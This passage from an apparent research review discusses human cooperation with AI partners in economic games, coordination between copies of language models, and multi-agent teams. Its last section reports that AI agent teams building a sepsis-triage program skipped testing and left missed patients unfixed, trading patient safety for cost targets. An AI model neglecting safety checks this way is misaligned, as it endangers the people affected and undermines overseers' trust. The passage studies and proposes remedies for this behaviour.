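| Game | Selfish choice if the partner cooperates | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first player** | Cooperate | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| **Trust, second player** | Defect | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
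| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Defect | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| **Chicken** | Defect | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| **Stag Hunt** | Cooperate | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People cooperated significantly less with the AI than with a human in the three rows where a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The difference was not significant in the other two rows. People's expectations of AI and human partners did not differ significantly in any row, so distrust doesn't explain the lower cooperation. Distrust is an especially poor explanation for the second player in the Trust game, who already knows that the partner has cooperated.

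The first player in the Trust game might cooperate only in the hope of earning 70 instead of 30, so a second player could feel there was no kindness to repay. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a Reciprocity game in which the partner takes a risk for the participant but has nothing extra to gain. The participant then chooses between an equal split and taking everything. When the partner was human, 43 per cent of participants chose the equal split, compared with 22 per cent when the partner was an AI. Those who took everything also felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

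Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma also leaves a player ahead of a cooperative partner, so some people might defect just to beat the machine. The Stag Hunt results count against this explanation. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead, 50 to 0, but earns 50 points less than by cooperating, and few people who expected the AI to cooperate defected.

### Expecting cooperation without thinking "we"

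The similar results in the Stag Hunt don't show that people reasoned as a team with the AI. With these payoffs, cooperating is the selfish choice for anyone who thinks the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. When Karpus and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, those who cooperated with an AI were more likely to give selfish reasons and less likely to mention mutual interests than those who cooperated with a human.

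The 75 per cent of people who returned the favour to a human in the Trust game may have reasoned as a team, but they may instead have acted out of altruism, a dislike of unequal payoffs or a wish to avoid guilt. Karpus and colleagues discuss these explanations alongside theories of cooperative reasoning, including Sugden's. The drop to 34 per cent with a machine shows that people's motives for cooperating are much weaker when the partner isn't human, but it doesn't show which motives they are.

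The predictions in the Prisoner's Dilemma give a further clue. These are the numbers of people who cooperated, grouped by what they expected:

| | Expected cooperation | Expected defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Human partner** | 42 of 59 cooperated | 7 of 41 cooperated |
| **AI partner** | 28 of 52 cooperated | 8 of 49 cooperated |

If the team's objective is the average payoff, one-sided cooperation is worth 50 and mutual defection only 30, so a circumspect team reasoner should cooperate whatever it expects from its partner. Very few people did. Their choices fit Sugden's version better, in which people need assurance before they cooperate. But the choices also fit any other motive for repaying cooperation, and people who had already decided to cooperate may have assumed that others would do the same.

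The people who expected the AI to cooperate had as much assurance about its *action* as they would have had about a human's. But mutually assured team reasoning also requires reason to believe that the partner endorses the same form of reasoning. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may see a machine as cooperating because of its programming, and a human as choosing to give up some personal gain. If so, cooperating with the machine would not feel like a *mutual* sacrifice. In terms of Gold and Sugden's schema, people would expect the machine to do its part but not think it is reasoning as a teammate. Karpus and colleagues propose testing this suggestion, which their experiments don't establish.

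People also cooperate less with members of other social groups, but usually because they expect less cooperation in return. Karpus and colleagues conclude that their participants weren't simply treating the AI as an outsider, though that doesn't mean they treated it as a member of their own group.

### Five games against ChatGPT

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, obtained a less tidy result with 2,905 participants. In their experiment, an early 2023 version of ChatGPT sometimes made another participant's decisions, and that participant received the earnings. People cooperated less with ChatGPT even where exploiting it was impossible:

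| Decision | Human decides for the partner | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts the partner (Trust game, first player)** | 74% | 62% |
| **Cooperates (Prisoner's Dilemma)** | 56% | 49% |
| **Cooperates (Stag Hunt)** | 76% | 70% |
| **Makes the most popular choice (choosing a planet)** | 69% | 60% |

The Stag Hunt results hardly conflict with those of Karpus and colleagues, since both studies found a drop of six percentage points. Karpus and colleagues had about 100 people in each group, too few to detect such a small difference reliably, while Dvorak and colleagues compared two decisions by each of nearly 2,000 people. Asking the same person to choose once for a human and once for ChatGPT may also have encouraged people to treat the two differently.

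The findings on the first player's choice in the Trust game do conflict, because Karpus and colleagues found no drop there. A first player who trusts less presumably expects less in return. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on the experiment, explains the results by saying that participants assumed ChatGPT would betray them. The paper's evidence for this is much weaker. After the games, participants rated how trustworthy and cooperative each kind of partner was on a scale from 0 to 4, and gave humans 2.25 and ChatGPT 2.08. The difference is statistically significant, but both ratings are slightly above the midpoint.

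Karpus and colleagues asked participants for a prediction about the game they were playing, which is better evidence of what people expect in that game than a general rating. But the researchers had described their AI as human-like, which may have raised people's expectations. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* also found pessimism about machines. Its participants played a game in which a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, and they wrongly believed that artificial agents would contribute less. People's expectations evidently depend on the machine and the task.

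Distrust can't explain everything in the ChatGPT experiment either. Second players in the Trust game decided how much of 6 units to return if their partner trusted them. On average, they returned 2.55 units when a human had chosen to trust them and 2.35 when ChatGPT had made that choice. Karpus and colleagues found the same kind of drop, but a far larger one.

### Choosing the same planet

None of the experiments used Hi-Lo, but the planet game is the closest to it. Two players each pick Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars or Saturn without communicating. They get 5 each if they match and 2 each if they don't. The payoffs are the same for every planet, but Earth stands out, which makes it what economists call a focal point. It was the most popular choice.

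Nobody can gain by exploiting a partner in this game, so the drop from 69 to 60 per cent must have another cause. People might doubt that a program would pick Earth, because it doesn't live there. Consistent with this, Dvorak and colleagues found that payoff losses across the games were larger among people who found the AI's decisions hard to predict. The doubt was justified, because ChatGPT rarely picked the most popular planet.

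A team reasoner would have the same difficulty. Picking Earth is the best joint plan only if both players can single it out, and a person reasoning as a member of the team may still be unsure what the other member notices. The result therefore shows that people coordinated less successfully with a machine, but not necessarily that they did less team reasoning.

*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, calculated what two people would earn if both chose as they had with ChatGPT. They would earn 8.7 per cent less than if both chose as they had with a human partner in the planet game, 7.4 per cent less in the Stag Hunt and 3.2 per cent less in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Small doubts about a partner can therefore reduce earnings more where interests align, because the benefits there depend on both players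 making the same choice.

### When a person receives the machine's earnings

In follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. The belief that nobody receives the AI's points may therefore not fully explain the exploitation. But an institution is a distant beneficiary, and people might exploit the AI less if it earned money for a particular person.

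*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that acted on behalf of a human in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When people played the game once, they were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human. When they played it repeatedly for a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate. People will therefore sometimes exploit an agent even when it acts for a human. Because the difference in cooperation appeared only in repeated play, a test with one round may miss exploitation that appears later.

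Overall cooperation rates can hide the same behaviour. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), 402 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with choices called "go team" and "go solo". They cooperated with partners labelled human 50.7 per cent of the time and with partners labelled AI 47.8 per cent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people had expected their partner to cooperate in 41 per cent of defections against an AI, compared with 30 per cent of defections against a human.

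In the study by Bazazi and colleagues, exploitation rose from about 15 per cent of all choices with humans to 21 per cent with AIs. It rose similarly in the Prisoner's Dilemma of Karpus and colleagues, from 17 to 24 per cent. Bazazi and colleagues found a smaller overall drop in cooperation because fewer people defected against the AI out of distrust.

The word "team" might have encouraged some people to see the game as "ours", as Bacharach's theory would suggest. But every participant saw the word, so the experiment can't show whether it had that effect. The partner's labelled gender did make a difference. People exploited AIs labelled female more than any other kind of partner, and cooperated least with partners labelled male, whether human or AI.

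### A different result in Japan

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants:

| | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust, second player, Japan** | 66% | 56% |
| **Trust, second player, United States** | 75% | 34% |
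| **Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan** | 41% | 42% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, United States** | 49% | 36% |

Neither difference within Japan was statistically significant, but people there may still exploit AI to some extent. Karpus and colleagues calculate that their study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a drop as small as the one they observed across the two games. The evidence that people in Japan exploit AI *less* than Americans do is stronger, but it comes mainly from the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

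Guilt followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. People in Japan rated theirs at 2.5 after exploiting an AI and about the same after exploiting a human. Guilt may keep people in Japan from exploiting machines, but the study shows only a correlation. It measured guilt only in people who had defected, and those who would have felt guiltiest may have cooperated instead.

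Karpus and colleagues mention other possible reasons, such as greater concern for reputation or a greater tendency to imagine a person who benefits from the AI's earnings. A comparison of only two countries can't distinguish between these explanations. Most participants in Japan defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma whether their partner was a human or an AI, so their equal treatment of the two doesn't mean that they reason as a team with either.

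### Calling a computer a teammate

People can quite easily come to feel that a computer is on their team. In an experiment with 56 people, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, varied whether the person and the computer shared an identity and whether they were interdependent. People who were told that they and the computer depended on each other felt they were a team with it. They also saw it as more similar to themselves, saw themselves as more cooperative and were more open to its influence.

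This is some of the most direct evidence that people can identify with a group that includes a machine. The cue that worked also fits Bacharach's account of group identification. But these measures of affiliation don't show whether people would give up money for the computer. People may also find it easier to feel part of a team when nobody would gain by letting the team down.

More recent evidence suggests that how favourably people feel about a partner does not always match how much they cooperate with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner. Participants exchanged messages with their partner twice before each choice. In the main setting, they knew whether their partners were humans or machines.

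The machines were language-model agents with one of three personas. A cooperative agent tried to help the human, a selfish agent pursued only its own payoff, and a fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, slightly favouring its own. People cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other humans. They cooperated significantly less with both the selfish and the cooperative agents, even though the cooperative agents always kept their promises.

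All three kinds of agent talked with people and often reached agreements to cooperate, so conversation alone didn't remove the difference. The result fits the earlier suggestion about programmed kindness. A partner that always cooperates gives people no reason to think its cooperation depends on theirs, and over ten rounds they could learn that such agents were safe to exploit. A fair agent might look more like someone cooperating for mutual benefit.

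Participants who played with fair agents also expected more cooperation from *other people* than any other group did, including those who played with humans. This expectation was the strongest correlate of a person's own cooperation. Fair agents may therefore have succeeded by making cooperation seem normal, without leading participants to think in terms of "we".

Fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. This doesn't show that designers should make agents break promises, because the agents also differed in personality and in what they said. Wang and colleagues didn't test an agent that always kept its promises and refused to promise cooperation to people who seemed likely to defect.

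Participants rated the fair agents as more trustworthy, likeable and cooperative than human partners. They also reached agreements with the agents more often than with humans, but broke those agreements more often. A designer who relied on the ratings would overestimate how much people treated these agents as teammates.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, also found high cooperation when 126 people chatted with a newer model, GPT-5.2, during repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Neither player knew which round would be the last, so even a selfish person had reason to cooperate to keep the partner cooperating. This makes the result weaker evidence of team reasoning than the same cooperation rate would be with a new partner every round.

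### What ω to assign to a person

An agent that meets a stranger needs a starting value for ω, the probability that the person reasons as a member of the team. The experiments don't measure ω directly, but the cooperation rate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma gives a rough ceiling, because a team reasoner may cooperate while a selfish player should defect. Among the American participants of Karpus and colleagues, that ceiling is about 0.36 for people paired with an AI and 0.49 for people paired with a human. The true values are probably lower, because some people cooperate for other reasons, but they could be higher if some team reasoners defected because they lacked assurance about their partner.

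The same rates would be misleading in a stag hunt, where people who don't reason as a team may cooperate anyway. If non-members cooperate with probability *q*, the overall probability of cooperation is

ω + (1 − ω)q

assuming that all members cooperate. With ω at 0.36 and the 80 per cent cooperation observed in the Stag Hunt, *q* is about 0.69. An agent that treated all non-members as defectors would expect only 36 per cent cooperation and would choose the safe 50 points. By cooperating, it would earn 80 on average. Where interests align, the agent can therefore choose the best joint plan without believing that most people see it as a teammate.

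Where they conflict, the prior matters much more. Suppose an agent is the first player in the Trust game and its owner receives its points. Ending the game earns 30. Trusting the partner earns 70 if the partner returns the favour and nothing otherwise, so it pays if the probability of that is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. These are the first player's average earnings from trusting, using the rates from the two countries:

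| Second player | First player is human | First player is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 53 | 24 |
| **Japan** | 46 | 39 |

In the United States, a person who trusts a stranger gains points on average, but an AI that did the same would lose points. In Japan, the AI would gain. A single ω for all people is therefore too crude, and an estimate from games between humans is probably too high for an agent that people know to be a machine. An agent that maximised the pair's total would trust the partner in all these cases, because the pair gets 100 points even if the partner betrays the agent, compared with 60 if the agent doesn't trust. The agent's owner would therefore need some further safeguard against betrayal.

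Hiding the machine's identity might raise cooperation rates. Dvorak and colleagues found that people who didn't know whether they faced a human or ChatGPT behaved much as they did with a human. Karpus and colleagues warn that hiding it could backfire, because people who suspect that any stranger might be a machine may start to exploit humans too.

The agent could instead learn ω from its own encounters, if these include games where the person could have gained by defecting. But an agent that stops trusting people also stops finding out whether they would reciprocate. In the American Trust game, it would learn to take the 30 points every time, so it would get no new evidence if people later began to treat machines better.

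## Partners that are copies of the same model

Developers often build teams of agents from several instances of one language model. The instances have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but each has its own conversation and memory. Even if two instances have never exchanged a message, each has more information about how the other reasons than it could have about a person or another company's agent. This may give them better grounds for team reasoning.

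### The argument from copies

Suppose two copies of a model play Hi-Lo with the same prompt. Each can reason that its partner, which has the same weights and faces the same question, will reach the same conclusion. Then either both choose High and get 3, or both choose Low and get 1, so each should choose High. Sinishaw and colleagues connect this idea with *superrationality*, in which a player predicts the others' moves by reasoning about itself, because it knows they reason exactly as it does.

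The argument also changes the calculation for circumspect team reasoning. If an agent reasons as a member of the team, so does its copy, and ω is close to 1. The earlier calculation assumed that each player's membership was independent of the other's, and High did worse than Low only in pairs with exactly one member. Perfect copies are either both members or both non-members, so such pairs cannot occur, and members should play High however rare they are.

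In Gold and Sugden's Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies that make the same choice get 8 each if they cooperate and 6 each if they defect. This seems to favour cooperation even if both copies are selfish. A best-response reasoner would object that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that an agent gains by defecting whatever its partner does. If both copies accept this objection, both defect, even though each predicted the other's choice correctly. Sharing the same weights makes the copies likely to reach the same conclusion, but doesn't make them likely to reason as a team. The dispute matters less to the developer, who sets the policy for both copies and can choose the one that gets each copy 8.

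### Whether copies really think alike

Copies of the same model often match each other's choices. Sinishaw and colleagues scored outcomes on a scale where 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy and 1 is the best joint outcome. Even two fairly small models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt. However, the researchers told every model that its counterpart was a copy, so the scores don't show how much that information helped.

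Team reasoning may not be necessary for copies of the same model to coordinate, because they can match through shared habits, such as preferring an option in the middle. Aharon and colleagues gave models and people questions with several possible answers, and asked them either just to pick one, to guess what another participant would pick, or to coordinate. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If six out of ten players choose one answer and four choose another, the chance is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or about 47 per cent. The models beat people by the widest margin when they were only asked to pick an answer. Matching rose further when all the models came from one family.

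An agent can also overestimate how alike it and its copy are. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used the cat-and-dog game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Bob's guess at the animal gains or loses 10 points, and Alice can either give up 5 points to show it to him or signal with a light at no loss. As Alice, GPT-5.2 showed the animal about 75 per cent of the time, but only about 5 per cent when told that its partner was an identical instance of itself. It then almost always turned the light on instead, whichever animal it saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so if he guesses, the pair earns 0 points on average instead of the 5 it would earn if Alice showed him the animal.

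Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat, so it coordinated well with copies of itself. But GPT-5.2, playing Bob in a game with Gemini, treated the dog as the natural meaning of "on".

A free signal is worth the risk only if a model's habit is very stable. Suppose a model takes "on" to mean the cat with probability *q* each time it considers the question. Two copies then use the same code with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². To beat the guaranteed 5 points, they must share a code more than 75 per cent of the time, so *q* must be above about 0.85 or below about 0.15. A model could estimate *q* by answering the same question many times before it relies on a copy to agree.

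Newer models and longer reasoning don't reliably solve the problem. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 showed the animal more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2 did. Hayler and colleagues had more success with a "coordination-friendly definition", a set of general principles that all the agents receive in advance. With it, agents based on different models consistently chose the safe 5 points.

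### Two agents and two roles

In some tasks, thinking alike is a disadvantage. Suppose one agent must carry a crate through a gate while the other holds the gate, and each gets a payoff of 1 only if they choose different roles. Two joint plans are tied for best, so Gold and Sugden's schema yields no conclusion. If a copy expects its partner to choose the same role, it has a reason to switch, but the partner has the same reason and switches too.

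If the copies always do the same thing in the same situation, they fail every time. If each independently chooses to carry with probability *q*, they succeed with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which reaches its maximum of one half when *q* is one half. Identical agents with nothing to tell them apart can't do better than this, however intelligent they are.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the general version. If N agents choose independently among K options with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different options is at most

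(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

For three agents and three roles, the limit is 2/9, or about 22 per cent. It applies to any model and any prompt, as long as nothing makes the agents' probabilities differ.

Sinishaw and colleagues found this weakness in several of the smaller models they tested. These models scored below −0.5, where −1 is the worst possible outcome, when two copies had to choose different actions, but they scored above zero when the copies had to match. In larger games, with four to six copies and three actions, even matching was difficult. Every model tested scored below the equilibrium benchmark when the two teams had to spread their choices in similar proportions. The researchers left Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the group games because of cost, so stronger models may do better.

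### What breaks the tie

The agents can coordinate if something distinguishes them. If they arrive at different times, the second can see which role the first has taken. If they have different names, the one whose name comes first alphabetically can carry the crate. Private randomness also works if they can try again. If each agent tosses its own coin to choose a role, and tosses again after every failure, they have a seven in eight chance of choosing different roles within three attempts. They can then keep those roles.

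*LoopBench* (2025) tests language models on a related problem, in which agents in a ring each choose one of two colours and try to differ from their neighbours. It leaves out simple rules that always make the same choice in the same situation, because they provably fail when the ring is symmetric.

A name doesn't assign a role by itself. The agents also need a rule that links names to roles, and more than one would work equally well, including "the first in the alphabet holds the gate". Being copies helps here because the agents need to choose the same rule.

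Yuan and colleagues tested two copies of the same model on a task where they had to collect eight targets in ten steps without communicating. In one version, a target counted only if exactly one agent selected it, so the agents had to divide the targets. In the other, a target counted only if both selected it, so they had to meet. With the researchers' method, Theory of Scene, each agent works out whether the team should divide or meet, derives a division of labour for the whole team, and takes its own part. This closely resembles team reasoning, though Yuan and colleagues don't use the term.

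With the model's randomness turned off, two agents using the method and given identical descriptions completed 0.7 per cent of the tasks that required dividing the targets. Calling them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7 per cent, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100 per cent. But in a preliminary test, also with the randomness turned off, agents called Leader and Follower that reasoned about the scene without the method never successfully divided the targets.

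Yuan and colleagues also compared their method with agents that predict their partner's choice and respond to it. All the agents in the table had Leader and Follower labels and some randomness. In the last two columns, one agent saw the list of targets in reverse order.

| Method | Divide, same list | Meet, same list | Divide, reversed list | Meet, reversed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reason about the scene only** | 40.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
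| **Predict the partner and respond** | 72.7% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 1.3% |
| **Theory of Scene** | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 93.3% |

The agents that predicted their partner were right more than 90 per cent of the time when they had to meet, but only about 30 per cent when they had to divide. An agent that simulates its copy reproduces its own reasoning, which is of little use when the two need to differ. This is some of the most direct evidence that copies do better with a form of team reasoning than with best-response reasoning.

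Part of the method's success comes from its prompt, which in effect supplies a convention by telling agents to put the targets in a standard order and divide them by role. When the researchers gave the same instructions to the agents that predicted their partner, success at dividing rose to 88.7 per cent, but success at meeting fell to 68.7 per cent. The instructions alone therefore don't explain the difference.

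The last column shows the risk of relying on identical weights. Two copies that almost always completed the meeting task with the same list never completed it when one saw the list in reverse order, because each tended to choose the first target on its own list. Hayler and colleagues found that even renaming the light signals or translating the game into German changed some models' choices. Copies doing real work usually differ much more than this, because they have read different documents and had different conversations.

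### Thinking alike without wanting the same thing

A prompt can also give each copy a different objective, as when separate agents serve separate users. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, studied how objectives interact with beliefs about the partner. In each round of their game, two players received 10 points each and decided how many to contribute to a common pot. The pot grew by 60 per cent and the players split it equally, so a player got back only 0.8 of each point it contributed. But if the two players are copies that always contribute the same amount, C, each ends with 10 + 0.6C points, so by the argument from copies even a selfish agent should contribute all 10 points.

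The four models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, responded less consistently. When both players had instructions to maximise their own payoff, telling them that they were playing against themselves raised their contributions by about 2 to 3 points a round. When both had instructions to put collective welfare first, the same information lowered contributions by up to 2.8 points. Most of these effects shrank when the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped reminding the models who their partner was.

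In those games, the statement about the partner was false, because GPT-4o was playing with Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 with Qwen3. In a further study with four real copies, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told to put collective welfare first and knew its partners were copies. These models evidently do not interpret "your partner is you" in one consistent way.

Copies may also reason their way to the same selfish conclusion. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University compared models that reason step by step with models that don't (ScienceBlog, *Smarter AI Models May Be Selfish, Worse Team Players*). In one of their games, each agent can keep its 100 points or put them into a pool, which is doubled and split equally among all the agents. In a group of four, an agent that contributes gets back only 50 of its own 100 points. Four copies that all keep their points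 end up with 100 each, but they would have had 200 each if they had all contributed.

The reasoning models contributed less, and groups with more of them earned less in total. In mixed groups, the cooperative models contributed at first but cut back when the reasoning models gave nothing. The reasoning models sometimes earned more than their partners early on, so an owner who looked only at the first few rounds might think they were the better choice.

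### Whether the partner really is a copy

The false statements in Long and Teplica's experiment changed what the models did, so a defector could try falsely claiming to run on the same model as its partner. This claim is as easy to make as a promise to cooperate. By the earlier calculation, an agent that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with every partner that makes this claim leaves its owner better off only if more than three quarters of the claims are true.

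Even a partner from the same developer may behave very differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations of OpenAI models, the rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while the rate for Google's models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. An agent that mistook an older or newer version for a copy could badly misjudge ω. The mistake would matter less in coordination games, where all 25 models behaved much alike.

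### Mistakes that copies share

Teams often have agents check or vote on each other's answers. Suppose each of three agents is right 80 per cent of the time. The majority is right about 90 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80 per cent if they are copies that always make the same mistakes. In that case, their agreement is no extra evidence that the answer is correct. Different models may not make fully independent mistakes either. Yuan and colleagues cite several studies, including one on correlated errors, as evidence that even different models produce strikingly similar outputs.

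Still, mixing different models can help. *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (Engelland, 2026) describes experiments by Hidenori Tanaka and Liza Pavlova of NTT Research in which each agent sees a small piece of a flag and the group has to identify the country by talking. Teams of different models did better than teams of only the newest one, partly because the model that was worst at seeing the flag was the best at combining the others' reports. Accuracy peaked at about 16 agents, and larger groups tended to split into camps that each insisted on a different country.

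### When each copy knows only part of the answer

Teams of copies can do badly even when they share a goal and can talk freely about who does what. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took problems from law, finance, medicine and software and identified the smallest set of facts needed to solve each one. They gave all the facts to a single model or divided them among the members of a team. Averaged over eight models, the team's success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower than the single model's. It fell by another 19.9 points when the members had to find their facts in longer documents.

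Like the teams Marschak and Radner studied, these teams shared an objective but had different information. Each member can pursue the best decision and still be unable to identify which of its facts the others need. Limits on message length caused some of the loss. In one set of legal problems, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time with messages of up to 32 tokens (short pieces of text) and 78.6 per cent with up to 128.

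Members can also do harm by trying to contribute when their best part in the joint plan is to stay silent. In one test with tax problems, some agents received source documents but none of the necessary facts, and the team succeeded 21.2 per cent of the time. When Park and colleagues deleted those agents' messages and had the model make the final decision again, success rose to 68.9 per cent.

Park and colleagues trained one policy that every team member used, with a shared reward based only on the quality of the final decision. On new problems with four members, the average score rose from 33.5 to 41.1 per cent, and the share of problems in which every member spoke rose from 62.5 to 82.5 per cent. In a separate comparison, most of the gain came from better conversations between the agents, and hardly any from better use of what they had said. More participation didn't always help, however.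 In another experiment, a trained coordinator learned to question every member and still did so on a new kind of legal problem, but the score there barely changed.

### When checking is nobody's job

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked why a team of agents can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* had already reported this difference in 12 tasks, in which the teams were also better at achieving business goals.

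In one of their tasks, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27, which already brings the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

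Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model and had the same goal. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's program did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

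The main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they discovered it. The single agents' advantage averaged 24 points across the five models, but fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

In a sense, every programmer did its part. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that changes others' work without being asked can cause harm too. But the manager's plan assigned no one to check the whole program. A team reasoner would have to notice that a better joint plan exists, and then someone would have to take on the checking.

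Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw didn't close the gap in the sepsis task. Neither did having the agents review each other's work. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. Together these brought the team back to the level of a single agent. Naming a lead without the document worked with three of the five models but gave uneven results with the other two.

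The role-choice game suggests a possible reason why naming a lead might work better than a general appeal. "We are a team, and each of us is responsible" gives all eight copies the same instruction, so none has more reason than the others to do the checking. Naming a lead distinguishes one copy, as the labels Leader and Follower did in the game. It also gives that copy permission to act outside its original task, which may matter just as much.

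The evidence is less clear in a second task, building a program that recommends news articles. The team did only 3 points worse than a single agent when both used Mythos Preview, and 12 to 17 points worse with the other models. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference. The evidence is also limited because all five models came from Anthropic. But in both tasks the safety lead ran on the same model as the programmers it corrected, so any improvement came from its assignment rather than better judgement.
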